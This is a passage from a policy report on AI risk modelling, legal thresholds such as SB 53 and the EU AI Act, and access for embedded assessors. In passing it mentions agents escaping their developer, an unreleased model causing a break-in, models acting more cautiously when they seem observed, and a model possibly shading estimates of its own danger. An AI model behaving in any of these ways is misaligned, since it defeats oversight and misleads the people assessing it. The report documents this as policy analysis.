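Multiplying invented values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.02 gives 0.0018, or about 1 in 560. The assessors would put the scenario in a broad band, perhaps "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100", rather than report that figure. They would then combine the band with a severity level to place the risk on a ten-level scale.

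Broad bands better reflect how much is known. In the ransomware example, the range of $6 million to $97 million would fill a band of that width by itself. But broad bands can also hide real improvements. A safeguard that cut expected losses from $24 million to $12 million might leave the risk in the same band, so the developer would get no credit for it. Someone also still has to judge whether the chance of misuse is closer to 0.1 or 0.001, which would move the result by two bands.

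### What 22 experts could not agree on

Jackson and several of her co-authors proposed another method in January 2026. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show how factors influence one another, to estimate whether an AI-assisted cyber threat has crossed a level that should trigger action. For example, the chance that a gang reaches a firm's files might depend on the AI model's skill, the firm's security and how quickly its staff respond, with a separate probability for each combination.

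SaferAI's risk models are also Bayesian networks, but very simple ones in which each step depends only on the previous step and the benchmark result. A fuller network can include the defences explicitly, but it needs far more estimates because ten yes-or-no influences on a single factor make 1,024 combinations. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent defenders reacting to attackers, who then change their methods.

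Jackson and colleagues compared the two approaches, discussed them at a workshop with 22 experts, and published the results in September 2026. Wisakanto and people from both teams helped write the paper, so this was closer to a discussion among the people building the methods than to an outside review, though they are frank about the problems.

The clearest agreement was that the field needs several risk models for the same danger, much as weather forecasters combine several models. Answers are more credible when models with different assumptions produce similar ones, and any differences show which assumptions matter. Two models might give very different estimates of the total loss but both show that backups prevent more of it than email filters do. That is enough for a firm deciding what to buy, but not for a regulator who has to compare the total with a limit.

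Participants were divided or unsure about much of the rest:

- **How detailed a risk model should be.** More steps can capture more of what happens in an attack, but many participants doubted that the data justify them. Extra detail can make a guess look like a measurement.
- **Who should provide the estimates.** Few people know both AI and, say, biological weapons. Good general forecasters sometimes match specialists, but nobody has shown that they can do so on a question as technical as one step of a cyber attack.
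- **Whether AI models can stand in for experts.** Some participants objected that there was too little evidence that it works. Others wanted to test it because human experts are so scarce and expensive.
- **How to validate a risk model.** Modellers usually compare predictions with what happened. For AI catastrophes this would mean waiting for the events that the models are supposed to help prevent.

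They did not agree on a schedule for updating risk models either, though most thought that new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, should prompt an update.

### Why the numbers might mislead

Some of these problems are worse for loss of control than for crime. Analysts can estimate how AI would change ransomware by starting from the attacks that already happen. Loss of control has no such baseline, because the danger doesn't exist without AI. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gives analysts one real case of an early step, but not of the later steps needed for people to lose control permanently. Murray and colleagues believe their method could also work for loss of control, biological weapons and manipulation, but they have tested it in depth only on cyber attacks.

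An absence of past cases is some evidence of how rare an event has been. Thirty years without a certain kind of biological attack would support an estimate that the underlying rate was below about one attack a decade, but that estimate could not be applied to the next ten years if AI makes the attacks easier.

Asking more experts only partly helps. Averaging nine experts' answers cuts the typical error to about a third if their mistakes are independent, but it doesn't correct an error they share because they all read the same wrong reports. Simulated experts are an extreme case, since all five "specialists" were Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different instructions. That model's Cybench score also defined the current state of AI, so it was in effect estimating the danger of its own abilities. Jackson and colleagues warn about this circularity, which could become more serious if future models have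 reasons to make AI look safe.

Every risk model also omits something. SaferAI modelled nine scenarios, mostly of familiar kinds, and excluded new kinds of attack that AI might make possible. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can still show that an AI model is too dangerous to release, because adding scenarios can't reduce a total that already exceeds the limit. But a developer learns much less from a total below the limit, which is the result it would want to rely on, because the missing scenarios could push the risk above the limit.

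The rarest events are easy to leave out even within a scenario. In the example with AI, 120 attacks succeed each year and each causes a loss of $200,000. If one in a thousand successful attacks spread out of control and cost $1 billion, the expected loss would rise from $24 million to about $144 million a year. Such an attack would happen only about once every eight years, so in most years the recorded losses would appear to support the $24 million estimate. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates losses of this kind and recommend modelling them separately.

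In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on people's estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They point out that a probability can be based on suitable past cases, as an insurer's is, or on a well-tested theory. They argue that extinction caused by AI has neither, so the estimates are only people's judgements.

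A forecaster's record is little help in judging their estimate of a rare catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent a year and another at 0.01 percent. Ten years without one would give little reason to trust either forecaster more than the other, because even the first estimate implies only about a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe in that time. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones.

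Their argument is persuasive for extinction and for most loss-of-control scenarios. It is much weaker for ransomware, where an estimate can be based on past cases. That estimate may still be badly wrong, but people can check it against the new cases that occur every week.

### The case for writing the numbers down

Numerical predictions of risk can turn out to be wrong, which Murray and colleagues count as a benefit of using numbers. If a developer predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the increase doesn't appear in consistent records over the following years, someone has to go back and find the faulty assumption. A developer's claim that a risk is "moderate" is very hard to refute.

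Explicit estimates also show where people disagree. Before the Cybench pilot, two specialists might both have said that AI "significantly" helps criminals while one meant 33 percent and the other meant 60 percent.

Analysts can check parts of a risk model without waiting for a catastrophe by predicting the result of an uplift trial and comparing the prediction with what happens. If experts had recorded their predictions before the network break-in trial described earlier, its results would have shown how accurate their estimates were for the step of reaching internal machines. SaferAI's researchers hope to make predictions of this kind.

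Checking the total against real crime is harder. Criminals' methods, firms' defences and AI models all change at once, so a rise in ransomware losses might have little to do with AI. Many victims also keep attacks secret. A risk model could estimate AI's effect correctly but get the total wrong, or the reverse.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers once had the same dispute. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system. Its team, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated that a reactor's core had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting each year.

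Critics attacked the figure, and the commission appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In its 1978 report, the group approved of the basic method and wanted regulators to use it more. But it found that the study had greatly understated its margins of error, and the group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable.

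Two months later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. US power reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years by then, so the study's figure implied at most a few percent chance that a core would have melted. The accident didn't support the figure, though a single accident can't prove it wrong.

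The study's ranking of dangers was more useful than its estimate of the total risk, and it held up better. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk. The Three Mile Island accident involved all three, and regulators relied more on such analyses afterwards.

This is encouraging for AI risk models, whose rankings also seem more trustworthy than their totals. But nuclear engineers had decades to improve their estimates while the same plants kept running and operators recorded how often each kind of pump and valve failed. A frontier AI model may be out of date within months, so analysts will have to learn mostly from what stays the same between models, such as how gangs choose their victims and how often small firms can restore their files from backups.

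## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides?

The figures in AI laws measure either the computing power used to train a model or the size of a disaster. To turn them into a risk limit, someone would have to set the highest acceptable likelihood of a disaster, and governments have not settled who that should be.

### Thresholds for computing power

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than 10²⁶. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach the EU's threshold in about 12 days and California's in about 116.

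A model that crosses a threshold is still legal, but its developer takes on duties such as testing the model or publishing risk assessments. In the EU, crossing the threshold creates only a presumption that the model poses systemic risk. The provider can try to persuade the European Commission otherwise, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold.

Computing power is an input, so by itself it is a weak measure of risk. Suppose two developers each use 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model. One removes hacking material from the training data and gives access only to vetted customers, while the other lets anyone download its model. Both models count as frontier models under SB 53, but criminals could do far more with the downloadable one.

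Lawmakers use computing power to decide which models a law covers because it is practical. The California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. A developer can plan how many operations it will use, but can't be sure how well a model will break into networks until it exists. Outsiders have more trouble verifying the number of operations, because companies seldom publish it.

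The Californian threshold already misses some leading models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Anthropic's count includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results, as backslashN notes on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Another commenter there guesses that the largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, took more than 10²⁶.

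Under SB 53, a model's training compute includes the original training plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes by the developer. A model initially trained with 7 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore become a frontier model after another 4 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning. If Anthropic counted compute the same way, most of its 2026 models are not frontier models under SB 53, and the law did not require it to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it released them.

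Anthropic would still be a "frontier developer" if it had trained, or even started to train, a single model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It would then need a safety framework, because its revenue exceeds the law's threshold of $500 million a year. But a competitor could match Anthropic's smaller models without ever using that much compute to train one, and it would have none of these duties. In the EU, the strictest duties would apply to any model from either company that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

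California may change its definition. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature acts on them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power.

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for a US federal law. To spare small companies, the law would apply only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may take less computing power over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense. If the number of operations needed for the same capabilities halved each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ today would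 take fewer than 10²⁵ in four years.

### Casualty and damage figures

SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" comes closer to describing risk. According to the National Law Review, it covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

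These figures specify how severe the harm must be, but the law describes its likelihood only with the words "foreseeable" and "material". A $1 billion loss with a probability of one in 100 a year has an expected cost of $10 million a year. At one in a million, it is $1,000. A court might decide that the smaller risk isn't "material", but a developer can't tell from the law what probability between these two would be high enough.

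The definition also requires a single incident. In the ransomware example, 30,000 separate attacks at $40,000 each would cost $1.2 billion, but they would not meet the definition unless a court treated them as one incident, perhaps because one AI agent had carried them all out in the same week.

SB 53 uses the figures to determine which risks a large developer must assess and report. It doesn't prohibit the developer from releasing a model that poses such a risk.

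Anthropic has proposed a draft federal bill that would give similar figures a stronger role, as Politico first reported in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.

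"Imminent" refers to how soon the harm might happen, not how probable it is. Under the draft, the government could not block a model almost certain to kill 40 people, but it might be able to block one with a 1 percent chance of killing 60, although the expected number of deaths would be 0.6.

Critics object that the draft lets technology companies "dictate acceptable body counts", as Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) puts it. The objection is partly unfair, because the figures match those California's elected legislators had already adopted. But the legislators used them to decide which risks companies must report, not when a government may stop a model.

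### A limit with a frequency

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, has a criterion for disasters of about the same size. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year. This criterion applies to a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical plant. HSE based it on a study of the risk that society had been prepared to tolerate from the industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames.

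| Source of the figure | Size of the harm | Likelihood | What the figure decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | "Foreseeable and material" | Which risks a large developer must assess |
| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable, imminent" | When the government may block a model |
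| HSE | 50 or more deaths | More than 1 in 5,000 a year | When the risk is intolerable |
| ONR, upper level for a nuclear site | 100 or more deaths, at once or eventually | More than 1 in 100,000 a year | When the risk is unacceptable |

An AI regulator could copy the form of HSE's criterion, but it would have to decide what the limit applied to. A chemical plant is a distinct site with its own list of possible accidents, so the limit can apply to the plant. If 20 frontier models each just met a limit of one in 5,000 a year, the chance of a disaster from at least one of them would be about one in 250 a year, assuming the risks were independent. Applying the same limit to each company or to the whole industry would allow a different total risk. An industry-wide limit would protect the public better, but regulators would then have to divide the allowed risk among competitors.

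The regulator would also have to say how sure a developer must be that its AI model is under the risk limit. In the earlier risk model, the best estimate put the AI model under its limit, but there was roughly a one in five chance that it exceeded the limit, so a regulator could reasonably have accepted or rejected it.

### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend that companies set a limit on risk and use it to help choose their capability thresholds. Because risk estimates are not yet reliable, companies would then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. One example of a risk limit is that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a model to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

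In the ransomware example, the limit of £5 million a year allows 125 added attacks at £40,000 each. If safeguards stop two thirds of added attacks, the model could cause up to 375 without them and still stay within the limit with them. That is 3.75 percent of the existing 10,000 attacks. The developer would ask specialists which hacking tasks a model could complete if it were able to raise attacks by that much. Those tasks would become the capability threshold, and any model that could complete them would need stronger safeguards.

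According to Koessler and colleagues, the main advantage of a risk limit is that it is more principled than a capability threshold. It specifies how much harm is too much, which a capability threshold only implies. A company could also use the same limit to set capability thresholds for both hacking and biology, so that it isn't unknowingly stricter about one danger than the other.

Koessler and colleagues' main reservation is that risk is much harder to evaluate reliably than capability. An error in the risk estimate would carry over into the threshold. If the true effect were three times what the specialists expected, a model exactly at the threshold would add 375 attacks a year even after safeguards, at a cost of £15 million. But because the developer had written down how it got from the limit to the threshold, someone could find the mistake and correct it. Koessler and colleagues think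 risk limits should arguably play a more direct role if the estimates improve.

This method would make the companies' present thresholds easier to justify with little extra work, since they would keep testing for capabilities as they do now. It doesn't settle who should choose the £5 million figure. Koessler and colleagues want companies to start, but they think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set the limits in the end.

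### Who should set the limit?

AI companies know the most about their models and can act fastest. They also receive the income from a release, while much of the harm falls on other people. Suppose a release would bring a company £8 million in profit and cost small firms £12 million in ransomware losses. Unless the company had to compensate those firms, it would gain from the release even though the losses exceeded the profit by £4 million.

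Companies could reduce the pressure to accept more risk than their competitors by adopting the same limits. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that each developer commit to "common limits" and cross one only after reaching a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model has learned to predict text before later stages of training.

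Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so that stage of training could make a model much better at hacking without changing its loss. Like computing power, loss also doesn't measure harm, so companies that adopted a common limit on it would still have to decide how much risk they were accepting.

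Regulators have no product to sell and can demand confidential information. California published recommendations in November 2026 that would have the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards for all AI companies. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In the UK, the chair of a parliamentary committee wants a single AI regulator to set and enforce policy (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026).

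A regulator's expertise is more useful for estimating a risk than for deciding whether people should have to bear it. The UK's nuclear review would leave the national standard for tolerable risk to the government.

One option in Anthropic's framework would give regulators less discretion by preventing a government agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk. The agency could act only if the company's risk assessment or an independent evaluation found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite the safeguards, or if the company had failed to get a proper evaluation. This would protect companies from arbitrary decisions but leave evaluators to decide what "significant" means. Under the draft bill, AI companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. A judge in Washington could then halt a model, according to The News International's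 *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Evaluators and judges are well placed to check whether a model exceeds a limit, but they have no better claim than a regulator to set that limit.

Parliaments have the strongest claim to decide, because voters can remove their members. The UK's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds" in the country's approach to AI safety. Its report *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, concludes that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept, with advice from researchers. Governments normally reply to such reports within two months, so a response is due in January 2027.

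Members of Parliament would have to choose a limit on risk while specialists still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*, House of Commons briefing). Parliament also changes laws slowly. It could get around both problems by deciding what kinds and amounts of harm are tolerable and letting a regulator work out the technical rules. US aviation law and the FAA's guidance already divide the work in roughly this way.

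Public panels could tell legislators what people think after hearing the evidence. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence decides which treatments the health service in England should pay for. In 2002, it set up a Citizens Council of about 30 members of the public. The council considered questions of value, such as whether a patient's age should affect the decision, and the institute used its advice but kept the final say. A panel on AI could discuss whether 50 deaths in one disaster are worse than 50 separate deaths.

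A panel's answer may depend on how the organisers phrase the question. A risk of one in 5,000 a year may sound small, but it adds up to about 1 percent over 50 years. A panel of thirty also can't represent everyone a model might affect, many of whom live in other countries. Panels are therefore better suited to advising a parliament than to replacing it.

### The case against a single limit

One number can't cover all the harm an AI model might do. A limit in pounds is a poor fit for discrimination, and one in deaths wouldn't cover most ransomware. Even for deaths, the UK has no single limit. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's upper level for nuclear sites applies to accidents with twice as many deaths as the Health and Safety Executive's criterion, and its maximum frequency is 20 times lower.

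It is also unclear how a limit should change with the size of the disaster. A one in 5,000 chance each year of an event that kills fifty people works out to an average of 0.01 deaths a year. If a regulator allowed the same average for an event that killed all eight billion people on Earth, the limit would be about one in 800 billion a year. No developer could show that its model met such a limit. If the regulator chose one in a million instead, it would be accepting an average of 8,000 deaths a year. For the worst outcomes, it may be more useful to require particular safeguards, as the FAA does with its rule on single failures.

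The most serious objection to a limit on harm is that it leaves out the benefits. Medicines regulators accept severe side effects from a cancer drug that they would not accept from a headache pill. An AI model that helps criminals carry out 300 more ransomware attacks may also help small firms find their security flaws and prevent 500. The £5 million limit would block that model if only the added attacks counted towards it, even though releasing the model would reduce the total number of attacks by 200.

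A developer can also exaggerate a model's benefits by counting those of AI as a whole. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the UK's economic output. That would cover the cost of 950,000 ransomware attacks, so almost any risk from one model would look small beside it. A developer deciding whether to delay a model for three months to improve its safeguards should count only what people would lose by waiting.

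The two levels that nuclear regulators use allow this kind of weighing. HSE, which uses a similar approach, calls a risk tolerable when society is willing to live with it for certain benefits and is confident that someone is controlling it properly. If a risk fell between the two levels, an AI developer would have to pay £1 million for a filter that prevented 100 ransomware attacks and £4 million in losses, but probably not £10 million for one that prevented five attacks.

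## What can regulators and outside assessors verify?

People can be confident that a company controls a risk only if someone outside the company can check. In late 2026, regulators and outside assessors can check much of what an AI company did and how its models scored in tests, but nobody can verify that the remaining risk is acceptable, because there is no agreed limit to compare it with.

### Four kinds of claim

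Suppose the developer in the ransomware example makes four claims when it releases its model. It says that it tested the model before release, as its safety framework requires, and that the model completed 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks. It also says that the safeguards stop two thirds of the added attacks and that the remaining losses, £4 million a year, are acceptable.

Regulators might check these claims, and so might embedded assessors, who are outside specialists working inside a company for a time.

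| Claim | Evidence that would verify it | Who can get the evidence in late 2026 | Is there an agreed criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company followed its own procedure | Dated test records, minutes of decisions, staff interviews | The EU AI Office; embedded assessors, within their scope; California's Attorney General, in an investigation | Yes, the company's own framework, where it is specific enough |
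| Its test results are accurate | Records of individual runs, and the model itself to repeat them | The EU AI Office; embedded assessors, within their scope; the UK's AI Security Institute, if the company agrees | Partly; international guidance covers automated tests but not how accurate a score must be |
| Its safeguards work | Attacks by independent testers, records of misuse | The same bodies; for released models, anyone can try an attack | No; there is no accepted failure rate |
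| The remaining risk is acceptable | A sound risk estimate and a limit to compare it with | Nobody has both | No |

A company's claim that it followed its own framework is the easiest to check, since an assessor can compare the date of a test with the date of release. But it is also the least informative about harm, because a company can follow a lax framework perfectly.

To verify a test score, an assessor needs the records of individual runs. Suppose a developer uses a program to grade 100,000 runs. An assessor who regrades 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds no mistakes can be 95 percent confident that the program graded no more than about 1 percent wrongly. If the developer chooses the 300, the check shows little about the other runs. The EU Code of Practice requires companies to give the AI Office at least five random samples from each test. If a fifth of the grades were wrong,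 five samples would contain no wrong grade about a third of the time. Five samples may help the Office understand a test, but the Office would need many more to check the score.

One successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail. Testers who don't break it have shown only how long it withstood their attacks, and no standard specifies how long is enough.

An assessor could also check whether the £4 million follows from the developer's assumptions and whether those assumptions are reasonable. But evidence from inside the company would not settle whether small firms should have to bear the loss.

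A company can be right that its models pose little risk but wrong about whether they have crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR could check that threshold with a calculation, but it had no number defining "low" risk.

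### What regulators can demand

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models. If the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must give them access. It can also require a developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines for breaking the main duties, refusing access or supplying false information go up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

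In August, the Office sent formal requests for information, the mildest step available to it. If it ever rejects a company's argument that a risk is acceptable, it will have to defend that decision without a numerical limit in the Act to cite.

California has fewer ways to check. Under SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. The law bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. The Attorney General can sue over violations and demand records during an investigation. But SB 53 doesn't make any state body responsible for routine inspections or give one the power to test a model. ARI, which campaigns for stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media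 reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. That description of the law is fair, although a whistleblower may know about a skipped test that no document mentions.

The UK's AI Security Institute has the expertise to test models but can't require companies to submit them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model. Later that month, it emerged that the White House had asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews.

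The institute got its access back after 17 days and has since tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. But a gap that long is easily enough to miss a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after it judged the model's safeguards good enough.

### The terms for embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier AI companies let outside evaluators work in-house, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise the same day.

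Anthropic's arrangement with METR came first, and the company described it on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools. Anthropic can require METR to redact sensitive information but can't veto its reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

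OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It can ask all four to redact confidential information and delay publication. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, sets out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gives its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for METR and for Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models.

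| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Main limit on what the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it develops them | Employee-like, for six people | Required redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safety controls | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and staff | Redactions; OpenAI must confirm what its staff said |
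| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a later study of its monitoring is planned | Saved versions of the model and records from that run | Redactions and possible delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | Redactions; no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
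| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Interpretability researchers embedded at OpenAI | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale. She says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved.

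Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's team over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Under the rule about staff conversations, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule is understandable, because employees can be mistaken or speak loosely. But it also gives OpenAI some control over the kind of evidence most likely to surprise outsiders.

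Under its agreement, Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish the results for that model. An unreleased research model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face break-in, so the public might learn about a similar problem late or not at all. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

Apollo, METR and Transluce have all secured the right to disclose how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also publish a record of the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. These rights make it harder for a company to conceal that it has withheld information, but they can't replace the evidence itself. In the first assessment at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic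 had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, but no other outside expert can examine it.

### What deeper access adds

An assessor who has only a company's report can judge whether the conclusions follow from the evidence in it, but can't tell what the company left out. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

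Assessors can use interviews and further documents to follow up on gaps in their information, provided they notice the gaps and know what to ask for. For a 2025 review of a pilot risk report, for example, Anthropic gave METR internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

Assessors who test the finished model themselves don't have to take the company's word for the results. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests still come too late. The problem that led to the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so a test shortly before release could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's own practices, such as whether it monitors every agent its staff run, and even a perfectly accurate test of the model would not reveal an unmonitored agent.

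With employee-like access, assessors can look for problems nobody has thought to mention and compare what a company publishes with what it believes. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The public statement matched the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two, which outsiders needed to know to judge whether Anthropic had reached its threshold.

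Auditors primarily need access to people, according to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs an expert to match each role on the development team, and such experts are scarce.

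An assessor who works inside a company and uses its internal tools may see slightly more cautious behaviour from a model than a customer would. Krywko describes a Transluce experiment that kept the tasks the same but changed the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab.

### The case against deeper access

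Each additional person with access to a model or its training methods creates another possible way for them to be stolen. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a large amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had accidentally exposed, but they failed. METR (2026) believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

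These incidents are a good reason not to send secrets to an assessor's own computers, but a weaker reason to reject embedded assessment, in which assessors work on the company's premises and equipment. A company has to protect itself against its own staff anyway, and six more people would add little to a workforce of thousands.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the assessor's published report could reveal them. Anthropic said it redacted information that could accelerate other AI developers. The redactions serve its commercial interests, but they may also help safety. If METR described exactly how Anthropic doubled its pace of research, less careful companies could use the same methods.

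A company could show the full evidence to a few more assessors under the same duty of confidentiality, so that a second team could check the first team's judgement without making the evidence public. Regulators could also check it, since the EU's AI Office can demand confidential documents. The public would still have to trust whoever reviews the evidence, but would no longer have to rely on one organisation that the company chose.

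### Who chooses and pays the assessor?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small, Anthropic can revoke its access at any time, and it is too close to the companies it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were bound by the independence rules for accountants.

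Embedding could strengthen those ties. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko it was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because assessors may come to see the people they're judging as colleagues. The field is also small. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, advises California on implementing SB 53. It lists two writers who now work elsewhere, one at Anthropic and one at the state office that receives incident reports, and an adviser who is now at OpenAI.

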